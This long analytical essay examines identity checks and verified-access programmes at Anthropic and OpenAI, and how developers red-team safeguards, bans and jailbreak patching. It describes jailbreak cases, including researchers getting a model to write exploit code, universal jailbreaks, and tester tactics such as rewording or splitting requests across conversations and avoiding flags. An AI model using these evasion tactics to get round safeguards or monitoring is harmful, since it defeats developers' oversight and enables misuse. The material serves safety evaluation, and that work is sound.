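In April 2025, a year before Anthropic began asking Claude users for ID, OpenAI launched Verified Organization, a status that gives developers access to its most advanced models through the API. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an applicant needs a government ID from a country where OpenAI supports the API, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Singh (2025) reported in *Business Standard* that OpenAI aimed to reduce unsafe use and that some organisations wouldn't qualify.

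Because each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, someone whose newly verified organisation loses access has to wait to verify another with the same ID, even if OpenAI never links the two organisations. But the limit by itself allows about four organisations a year per ID. To keep a person out for longer, OpenAI has to recognise the ID and refuse it.

OpenAI is also stricter than Anthropic about failed attempts. A user named ryanlldridge described on OpenAI's developer forum how they had submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical document. OpenAI rejected it, and the organisation could not apply again. A reply in the thread confirmed that one rejection can prevent further attempts. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a contact form. OpenAI's rule gives a forger fewer chances to learn what passes, but it can also block an honest developer because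 of one bad photo.

Individuals may have to show ID too. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally asks for a government ID to confirm that a user is eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions. OpenAI can therefore check people who use ChatGPT without an organisation, but "occasionally" suggests that most of them have never shown a document.

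### Legal duties

Governments require banks to check customers' identities, partly to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes similar checks on users of models with dangerous capabilities as an option for AI developers. Anthropic cites "legal obligations" among the reasons for its own checks but doesn't name a law.

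The US government briefly imposed a rule on Anthropic that would have required something close to an identity check. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026), Anthropic switched the models off for everyone and claimed this was the only way to comply. That is plausible, because it had been checking IDs for only two months, and only for some users, so it couldn't have known most users' nationality. Collecting a driving licence from every user wouldn't have been enough either, because licences don't usually show citizenship.

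The government later lifted the order. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. None of these conditions requires Anthropic to check identity, although a report of malicious activity is more useful if it names the user. The Commerce Department can reimpose restrictions, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to verify more people. If Anthropic knew its users' nationalities, it could comply with a similar order without cutting off its American customers.

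Anthropic launched the checks in April and published the new privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order. The Next Web found the policy's timing difficult to separate from Anthropic's conflict with the government, but the company's spokesperson denied that the policy was related to the two models, and the dates support that denial.

### Privacy and anonymity

The most obvious objection is that ID data can leak, and people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that users would have little recourse if a verification partner went bankrupt or was hacked.

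Persona has had one security incident. According to The Next Web, roughly 2,500 of its files were accessible on a US government-authorised endpoint. The full extent and sensitivity of the exposure remain unclear, so the incident does not establish that anyone's passport leaked. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then dropped it after users objected to the company's ties to the investor Peter Thiel, whose venture firm has backed both Persona and Anthropic. A shared investor may be a reason for distrust, but it is little evidence of how well Persona protects its data.

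Anthropic replies that it collects as little data as it can, encrypts it in transit and in storage, and doesn't train models on it. It also limits by contract what its partners may do with the data. Leaving the images with Persona probably reduces how many a break-in at Anthropic would expose, but it makes Persona a more attractive target. In June, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* stated that the data stayed between the user, Persona and Anthropic, but the current version refers to "our fraud prevention partners" without specifying how many there are.

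The law gives users some protection. As The Next Web notes, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers facial geometry, and a company that collects it without valid consent can owe $1,000 to $5,000 each time. In 2021 Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under this law. European law sets stricter conditions for biometric data than for ordinary personal data.

Whether users consent freely is open to dispute. In PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026), the technology lawyer Tanya Chib points out that the policy describes verification as a choice but doesn't explain what happens to people who refuse. Under European law, she argues, consent is valid only if people can refuse without negative consequences. According to UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts*, users may be unable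 to send requests until they complete the check, which would clearly be such a consequence. Anthropic's policy also cites other legal grounds for preventing abuse, such as the company's legitimate interests, so the checks may not depend on consent alone.

Even if nothing leaks, people lose some anonymity. They ask assistants about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and may do so less freely once a company has their passport. Greenblatt accepted that privacy concerns could block monitoring on a company's main service. He thought companies should make clear that requests to powerful models aren't private, much as emails to a contractor aren't. Telling users this is honest, but it doesn't restore their privacy. Checking only flagged users, or only those who want access to dangerous capabilities, preserves more people's anonymity, but it leaves the company without an identity record for many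 of the users it later bans.

### People without the right documents

A check also excludes honest people who can't pass it. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper IDs or licences stored on a phone, which shuts out people who have lost a passport and have only a paper replacement, and people whose only licence is digital. Its current instructions also call for a phone with a camera, whereas in June a computer with a webcam was enough. OpenAI requires an ID from a supported country, which shuts out some people who live and work legally elsewhere. Its 90-day limit also causes trouble for people who run several organisations, as the developer in the forum thread complained.

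Companies can offer alternatives, such as an appeal to a human or a wider choice of documents, but each alternative also gives a banned person another way back in. The fairest arrangement would probably let people who can't pass the identity check use the assistant for ordinary requests. A company could keep the strict check for requests where a banned person who returned could do serious harm.

### Bans after Russian passports

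In October 2026, several Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), he had paid for his subscription two days earlier and received no explanation. Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" of Usage Policy violations without naming any.

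Anthropic's list of supported countries excludes Russia, but its regional policy doesn't mention nationality. In April, vc.ru reported that a passport had to come from a supported country. On its help page, Anthropic says it accepts IDs from most countries and doesn't mention such a rule. The company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report on 29 October.

If the complaints are accurate, several accounts were banned only when their owners showed a Russian document, which suggests that the passports played a part in the bans. But a ban based on nationality alone wouldn't explain every case. UA.News mentions people who passed with Russian driving licences, and Meduza found that some users with Chinese passports had passed too, although Anthropic doesn't support China either. Meduza also reported that the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit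 for another country. Anthropic may therefore treat a passport as evidence of where somebody lives unless other evidence contradicts it.

The passport may also have only added to evidence that Anthropic already had. The Insider reports that suspicious activity can trigger a check, so the people who had to show ID were not a random group. Yuri Brisov, a lawyer whom Kommersant interviewed, saw no campaign against Russians. He thought they suffered indirectly from Anthropic's efforts against evasion, because many of them need VPNs and unofficial payment methods to use Claude. This could explain bans inside Russia, but it is a less convincing explanation for the ban of a subscriber in New Zealand. People who lost their accounts are also more likely to post about it than people who passed, so nobody can work out from these reports how often a Russian passport leads to a ban.

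These bans probably did little to prevent dangerous misuse, and they may make identity checks less effective. Dushkin told Kommersant that he still had access to Claude, perhaps because he had never submitted documents. If honest users conclude that showing a passport is riskier than ignoring the request, more of them will abandon a flagged account and open another, just as a misuser would. Anthropic would then have less reason to treat a refusal as a sign of bad intent.

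## Identity checks that open restricted abilities

Companies also use identity checks to give some users access to restricted abilities, so the check partly replaces the model's refusal. For example, a model may refuse to write code that breaks into a computer when a member of the public asks, but write it for a security professional whose identity and work the company has checked.

Identity checks that open restricted abilities build on *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which proposed that developers keep a model on their own computers and offer people controlled use of it instead of handing out copies. Some controls are part of the software, while others are procedural and govern who gets access and for what purpose. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data. It could also leave the model unchanged,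 vet users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis tool. Shevlane suggested that developers could offer different levels of access to different kinds of user.

A developer that hands out copies of a model has no middle option between full access and none. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. As Shevlane points out, this gave full access to anyone who found a substitute for the code online and none to people who couldn't replace it.

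Vetting is most useful where the text of a request reveals little about its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could send the same question, and no classifier could distinguish them from the question alone, but evidence about the person might make that possible.

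Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August it changed the classifier, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists couldn't really use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives these biologists more permissive safeguards.

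### One model with two levels of safeguards

The clearest example is a pair of models Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can subscribe to Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only through "trusted access programs" for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. At launch, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, according to the technology site tbreak.

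The public therefore uses a model that can do the dangerous work, and its safeguards have to block that work. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin is easier to defend when the professionals who lose most from it can get their work done another way. Verified access may make the public version safer, because the company is under less pressure to loosen the safeguards.

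### What the programmes check and unlock

Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, which replaced a single level in October 2026. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks an organisation's computer systems with permission, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a weakness in software.

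| Level | Who may apply | What the applicant must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, the nature of the work, secure logins | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming weaknesses |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of offensive security work, staff background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
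| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, identity, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Apparently organisations only | A review of the organisation | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, and access to special cyber models |

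To apply for Defense Access, an individual signs in to Anthropic's portal, passes an identity check, describes their security work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, which it currently misses because of high demand. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

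At every level, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval for cyber work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access on behalf of customers, who may not prompt the model themselves. Otherwise, an approved firm could resell access to people nobody had vetted.

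Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This gives it a penalty between a warning and a ban, since a user can lose the extra abilities but keep the ordinary account. Professionals who rely on those abilities would find this a serious loss, so the threat of losing them probably deters these users more than a ban deters someone with a free account.

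OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further levels for people who could prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. An organisation's answers on the application form become part of its contract with OpenAI. Individuals must show a government ID and log in with a physical security key. The key makes the account harder to steal, which matters because a verified account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. OpenAI warns on its help page that people who turn off the required account security can lose their approval and must then verify their identity again, though they keep their ordinary ChatGPT account in the meantime.

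The abilities that approval opens also depend on how dangerous the model is. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. When it released Astra in September 2026, it announced that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Blue users get the same safeguards on Astra as the public, and only Red users get fewer refusals. OpenAI is working to reduce refusals for Blue users too. For now, Astra may refuse a question that GPT-6 Sol would answer for the same approved user.

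### The June 2026 order

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 also limited who could use a model, but by nationality rather than by profession, which the verification programmes use. It came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an earlier pair built on one model. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

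Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the bypass was narrow and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 denied them little they couldn't get elsewhere.

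Nationality was a crude criterion because the bypass would work just as well for an American criminal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration was worried about foreign armies and intelligence agencies. That makes the criterion less arbitrary, but an intelligence agency can still use the model through an American.

After switching both models off for everyone, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

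Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back earlier for some users, when the government approved its use by a set of US organisations on 26 June. Approving a risky model for known organisations was apparently easier than approving a safer one for the general public.

### Whether such a rule can work without identity checks

A company can enforce a rule about location fairly well without knowing users' names by checking their internet addresses and payment cards, although VPNs get around some of these checks. The same checks don't show a user's nationality. The June order also covered foreigners living in the United States, because American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export".

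An AI company can leave identity checks to its customers by supplying only organisations and making them responsible for their own staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to identify which foreign nationals could reach the models, including through internal tools that send requests automatically. Customers are often better able to do this because the AI company may see which business sent an API request but not which employee. Later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan reports, so it could start with organisations it already knew.

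Rules that limit a model to certain professions are easy to evade if nobody checks users' claims. Anyone can type that they are a penetration tester, and someone planning misuse has every reason to. Enforcing a rule about who may use a model therefore requires somebody to check users' identities, unless the company is willing to trust what users say about themselves or withdraw the model from everyone.

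### Fairness to independent researchers

Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher levels, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a public credit must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work for clients. Someone who has just left a large company to work alone would not meet these requirements, even though their skills and intentions haven't changed.

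The reasons for the difference are that an organisation can supervise its staff and has contracts and a reputation to lose. But certificates and company age show how established someone is more than how trustworthy they are. Individuals can still get Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models, although the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions only vetted organisations. The process can also be quick. One security researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved in the afternoon, though this was a single case from the programme's early months, when it had only one level.

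OpenAI excludes people who are under 18 or in regions where Daybreak isn't available. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, which makes it hard for an honest applicant to correct a mistake. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

Excluding outside researchers also affects people who never wanted the restricted abilities for themselves, because these researchers need access to look for faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publish. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that access programmes could entrench inequalities among researchers, and recommends that academia and industry agree on standard rules for granting access.

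Shevlane anticipated the broader complaint that structured access gives too much power to developers, which have a commercial interest in their own decisions. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and proposed a shared platform where experts would decide who gets access to many developers' models. He doubted that giving everybody a copy would spread power evenly, since each user would be free to use the technology but have no say over how others use it. That is a good argument against open release, but it does little to help a researcher whom a company turns down today. Both companies still make most of these decisions themselves, and where Anthropic shares them, it shares them with a government rather than an independent body.

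### The verified insider

Vetting can establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do with the answers. An employee of an approved firm may be planning a crime, or may start planning one after the firm gets access.

Even poor vetting reduces this risk by keeping the group small. Suppose one user in a million wants to attack a hospital's computers. Then 200 million public users would include about 200 such people, while 50,000 verified users picked at random would have about a 5% chance of including even one. But dangerous people have more reason to apply. If they were 100 times as common among verified users as among the public, the verified group would include about five of them, each with access to much more help than public users get.

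Anthropic's seat limits follow this logic. At the two higher levels, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. If it exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose access until it is back within the limit. The background checks provide less protection than they appear to, because the organisation only has to attest that it carries them out. Team plans are looser still, because Defense Access on such a plan applies to every user, including people whose jobs don't involve security.

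After approval, the main protection is monitoring, which becomes harder because professional exploit writers routinely make suspicious requests. Anthropic requires human review by default and largely excludes Amazon's Bedrock service from the programme because Bedrock doesn't support such review. However, Anthropic lets some organisations use the programme without any data retention, which presumably leaves reviewers little to read afterwards.

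The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues doesn't cover verified insiders. Its red team represents novices with little money, whereas a verified insider may be an expert with access to an employer's equipment. A developer that used this method for its public model would need a separate safety argument for its verified users.

### A separate test for each level of access

A good test result for the public version therefore doesn't carry over to a verified one. If the verified version blocks fewer harmful requests, bans have to provide more of the protection, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a misuser needs 20 harmful answers, each blocked request leaves a flag, the third flag leads to a ban, and replacing a banned account takes ten minutes. If the safeguards block 99% of harmful requests, the misuser fails about 1,980 times, loses about 660 accounts and spends 110 hours replacing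 them. If a verified level blocks only half of the requests, the misuser fails about 20 times, loses about six accounts and spends roughly an hour replacing them. For the total to reach 110 hours again, each replacement would have to take about 17 hours.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, so a banned user who needed a new approval after each ban could lose more time than at the public level. This works only if Anthropic recognises the person, so that they have to apply under another name, and if it still detects misuse among many similar-looking legitimate requests. A developer would have to measure how reliably it does both at each level.

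Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, tests of what Mythos 5.1 can do also indicate roughly what someone could get from Fable 5.1 after defeating all its safeguards. Results about the safeguards themselves don't carry over from one to the other. Anthropic covers both in a single system card, where it reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms its Opus 5 model on almost all the cyber tests. OpenAI gave at least one restricted version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for separate evaluation of its abilities and safeguards.

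Developers also need to test their vetting. A developer could hire people to apply with false credentials, then record how many get in and how long it takes. OpenAI has already had to correct a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again, but didn't say whether the fault had let in people who didn't qualify.

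## The main evaluation and why bans are left out of it

Clymer and colleagues call their test of refusals, classifiers and misuse detection the main evaluation. The hypothetical developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and measures how much time each member spends getting them answered. Replacing banned accounts would add to that time, but the developer measures this delay in a separate test, the ban evaluation.

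### The requests, the testers and the grades

Experts on the threat write the requests. For a pathogen project, the set would cover each stage of the work, in the proportions in which a real misuser would need help. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set, because they might fit the safeguards to those particular requests. Some requests may be too dangerous to show even to the red team. The developer can substitute safer ones but has to justify doing so, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the originals.

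Testers can reword a request, split it into parts or spread it over several conversations, and assemble the answer from anything the assistant wrote. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas someone with a real project needs answers in the order the work requires.

The red team consists of contractors and members of the public. The developer hires the contractors for their skill at getting around safeguards and pays them a wage, plus a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply. Members of the public take part through a bounty programme and earn money only for requests they get answered. The contractors shouldn't own shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the attack to fail so the company can release the model. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. This keeps the others motivated, but some of those dropped may only have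 been unlucky.

Testers may use anything a novice could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would. Google DeepMind goes further in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, giving the red team extra advantages because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the team does.

When testers think they have an answer, they submit it for a grade from 0 to 1, where 0 means no help and 1 means as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Comparing answers with the unprotected model's makes sense because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, though others barely do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak that OpenAI found by automated search and tried on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded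 at 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. An answer that lost equally little of its usefulness would get a grade of about 0.99.

Testers can submit an answer every five minutes, learn the grade each time and face no penalty for wrong answers. A novice has no such grader and may discover a mistake only when an experiment fails. Clymer and colleagues considered a more realistic version with heavy penalties for wrong submissions. That version works only while testers don't know the answers, and they would eventually learn them if the developer kept repeating the test.

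This produces one evasion cost curve for each tester, showing how many of their requests had been answered after a given time spent evading safeguards. The developer keeps the curves separate at this stage because averaging them would understate how much one very good attacker among ten mediocre ones matters.

### What stays on and what the developer switches off

The ban rule still runs during the main evaluation. When a tester's account collects enough flags for a ban, the developer tells the tester and adds time to their score, but the account keeps working.

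| Part of the safeguards | After release | In the main evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | On | On |
| Flags and the ban rule | On | On |
| Loss of the account | Follows a ban | A message and added time instead |
| Identity check for a new account | On | Not tested |
| Jailbreak patching | Every 24 hours | Every 24 hours or after three answered requests |

The main evaluation therefore tests whether the company would notice the misuse, but not how well it could keep the person out afterwards. A jailbreak that raises no flags adds no time to the score, however many answers it produces.

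Suppose one tester works carefully, gets ten answers in 30 hours and never triggers the ban rule. Another works fast and gets ten answers in 10 hours, but triggers it five times. If a banned user needs ten minutes to return, the fast tester's score is 10 hours and 50 minutes, much better than the careful tester's 30 hours. If returning takes two weeks, or 336 hours, the fast tester's score is 1,690 hours. Because pay depends on the score, testers have a reason to avoid bans even though they never lose an account.

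The hypothetical developer suspends accounts before it bans them, but Clymer and colleagues don't mention adding time for suspensions. Leaving out that time slightly understates the delay, which errs on the side of caution.

### Why lockouts would spoil the test

The AI Security Institute accepts red-team results either for all safeguards combined or for individual components. Testing all the safeguards together better reflects what a real misuser faces, but Clymer and colleagues leave bans out because testers who constantly lose their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become more volatile.

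An invented example shows how large both effects can be. Suppose a tester finds jailbreaks at random times, on average one per 20 hours of search, and the developer pays for 40 hours. The chance of finding nothing in *h* hours of search is e^(−*h*/20). The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the number of finds divided by the average.

| Hours left for search | Average finds | Chance of no find | Relative spread |
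|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for every tester | 2 | 14% | 71% |
| 20 for every tester | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 30 for half the testers, 10 for the rest | 1 | 41% | 112% |

If bans take up half of every tester's hours, the average number of jailbreaks found per tester falls from two to one, and the chance that a tester finds none rises from 14% to 37%. If some testers lose more time than others, the results vary even more, because they depend on luck with bans as well as luck in finding jailbreaks. The developer would then find it hard to tell weak testers from unlucky ones when deciding whom to drop.

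Leaving out the lockouts doesn't have to change the average result. With lockouts, a tester spends 20 hours searching and 20 hours locked out, and finds one jailbreak. Without them, the tester searches for 40 hours and finds two, and the developer adds 40 hours to the total to account for bans. Both versions average one jailbreak per 40 hours, but the version without lockouts gives the developer twice as many jailbreaks for the same wages. An effective identity check strengthens the practical case for leaving lockouts out. If returning takes two weeks, the first ban would end a tester's part in a one-week test, and the developer would learn almost nothing more from them.

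Twenty hours per jailbreak is more than some real models have required. The speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* estimated that one model took roughly five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. At five hours per jailbreak, a tester who lost half of a 40-hour budget to lockouts would still have less than a 2% chance of finding nothing. Lockouts weaken the test more as safeguards improve, and some safeguards have been improving quickly. For certain kinds of request, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

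The fear of a ban can also make testers search less, even before anyone loses an account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* warns that this risk alone may deter outside researchers who depend on their accounts for other work. The effect is probably smaller for contractors whose accounts were made for the test, since they have less to lose.

### A cautious stand-in for the real safeguards

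If the safeguards in the test were stronger than those in the released product, testers would struggle more than real misusers and the estimated risk would be too low. The safety case therefore includes the claim that the tested safeguards are a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, "holding out" the safeguards that the developer evaluates separately, here bans and identity checks. Holding them out means leaving them out of both sides of the comparison.

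Without that exception, the claim would be easy to defend, because safeguards are weaker without lockouts. But it would be useless, because the developer later adds back the time for bans and so can't also count the missing lockouts as a safety margin.

Refusals and classifiers are the same in the test as after release. According to Clymer and colleagues, the only remaining difference is how often the developer patches jailbreaks. If the developer patched only once a day during the test, as it does after release, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. A novice with a real project couldn't use so many answers at once, because most of the work happens away from the assistant. The developer therefore also patches during the test whenever a tester has had three requests answered, since experts think a novice could use at most three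 answers a day.

More frequent patching makes the tested safeguards stronger, so it is cautious only if the experts' figure of three answers a day is right. If a novice could use ten answers a day, a jailbreak would yield ten answers between updates after release but only three in the test. Three a day is plausible for laboratory work but much less so for attacks on computer systems, where one session can involve many steps. OpenAI's jailbreak test on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ran across hundreds of interactions with software tools.

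The developer also has to be careful about what information it uses for patching. In the test it can learn of every successful jailbreak, because testers submit the answers for grading. After release it will learn only of those that a classifier catches or somebody reports. If it used the graded answers for patching, it would fix jailbreaks it would otherwise have missed, and the safeguards would look better than they are. The safety case forbids training on the testers' requests except through patching, but it doesn't specify which requests may be used for patching.

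### Testing patching separately

The developer can also test patching separately. Bans would interrupt the main evaluation too often, but patching may rarely be used in it because testers find so few jailbreaks. Suppose ten testers work 40 hours each on a model that takes 400 hours to jailbreak on average. Together they can expect to find one jailbreak, and there is a 37% chance that they find none. A single jailbreak would still be too little evidence to judge how well patching works.

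Clymer and colleagues suggest getting more data from each jailbreak that testers find. The developer edits the jailbreak into several variants, gives each variant to a different tester and treats each as a separate "what if" case. Ten variants produce ten observations instead of one, but they all come from the same idea, so they are less informative than ten jailbreaks that testers found independently.

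The variants should also show whether a patch stops more than the exact attack that prompted it. Published results give only weak evidence on this. OpenAI found that, with its safeguards on, the universal jailbreak from its automated search succeeded at 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks, and that further protections reduced this to zero. That is a clear improvement against one known attack, but the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6, and it expected further testing to find similar ones after OpenAI had dealt with those it reported. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute had earlier developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it couldn't verify how well OpenAI's later updates worked.

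### How the added time can mislead

When a tester triggers the ban rule, time is added to their score, but they can carry on at once and apply what they learned from the failed attempt. A real misuser may have to wait two weeks to apply the same lesson, and the developer updates its models 14 times in that period. If each update had a 10% chance of stopping the jailbreak, the jailbreak would have a 23% chance of still working when the person returned. Real misusers may also give up after a ban, while testers earn money by continuing. Both differences make the testers more successful than real misusers and the estimate more cautious.

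Testers may also learn more from a ban than other users do. A tester who is told about a ban immediately can often guess which request caused it, while a real user may hear about it days later in a vague letter. Some tests give testers much more information than this. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a test of a monitor that looks for harmful patterns across conversations. The testers used a dashboard that showed whether the monitor had detected a request or would block it, how harmful the monitor rated it, and which earlier activity the monitor had grouped with it.

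The same dashboard had a button for clearing the monitor's record, and the main evaluation needs a similar reset. After a real ban, a misuser returns with a new account, which has no flags unless the company recognises the person. In the test, the tester keeps the old account. If the developer doesn't reset its flag count, the next flag may trigger another ban immediately and add too much time. A flagged history can also make a model, such as GPT-6 Astra, refuse more, so the tester would face stricter refusals than a misuser with a new account. Clymer and colleagues don't discuss resetting accounts, but without a reset the test would overstate how well the safeguards work.

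Ban rules may also behave differently on real traffic than in a test. Suppose a company bans any account on which more than 5% of a month's requests are flagged. A tester who makes 100 attempts at misuse and gets 20 flags has a rate of 20% and is banned. A misuser who makes the same 100 attempts on an account that also handles 900 ordinary requests has a rate of 2% and keeps the account. If regaining access after a ban takes two weeks, the developer would count two weeks of delay that the real misuser never faces. Testers have a reason to avoid flags, but no ordinary work to do on the account unless the developer gives them some.

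Human review can create a similar gap. Reviewers may respond quickly to a dozen test accounts they are expecting, and much more slowly to a backlog of thousands of real ones. The test doesn't count the harmful answers a real misuser gets while the case waits. The developer could reduce this problem by mixing test accounts into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which ones they are.

A less obvious problem is that testers work differently depending on how much time they lose to a ban. The fast tester in the earlier example chose well if they lose ten minutes to each ban, but very badly if they lose two weeks. Suppose the developer tells all testers that they will lose ten minutes, and most work fast. It then introduces a strict identity check and changes the ten minutes to two weeks in its records. The fast tester's ten answers now appear to take 1,690 hours, although a misuser who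 knew about the new check could work carefully and get them in 30, so the estimate would be more than 50 times too high.

The developer can avoid this by running the ban evaluation first and telling testers how much a ban actually hinders an attacker. If that later changes a lot, the developer should repeat at least part of the main evaluation. The two evaluations are less independent than they look, because the result of the ban evaluation affects how a sensible attacker behaves in the main one.

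### Whether real testers' accounts are exempt from bans

Outside a formal arrangement, people who test safeguards risk losing their accounts. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, doesn't allow red-teaming without prior approval. According to OpenRouter's *Red Teaming*, unapproved testing can lead to a ban from one provider's models or from the whole platform, while approval lets OpenRouter prevent an account from "being flagged". But an account that can't be flagged can't be used to test detection, so the main evaluation needs accounts that are flagged as usual but stay open.

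HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, offers a template policy that exempts good-faith AI research from terms of service that would interfere with it. A company that adopted the policy could still run its ban rule without enforcing it and record when the rule would have banned each researcher.

The clearest published example of exempt accounts is in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which reports that the company disabled its account-banning system for the AI Security Institute's testers. They began testing its biology safeguards in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI also gave them versions of the models with some protections removed and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors. It explained that these advantages, which real attackers wouldn't have, made the testing more efficient. This is close to the first of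 the two reasons Clymer and colleagues give.

The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the company strengthened the safeguards between rounds. Near the end, finding a universal attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably detect a real attacker and "eventually result in a ban". As in the main evaluation, detection worked normally while the lockout was off, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many bans the flags would have led to or how long those bans would have delayed an attacker. It is therefore unclear whether a ban would come before the first harmful answer or after many of them.

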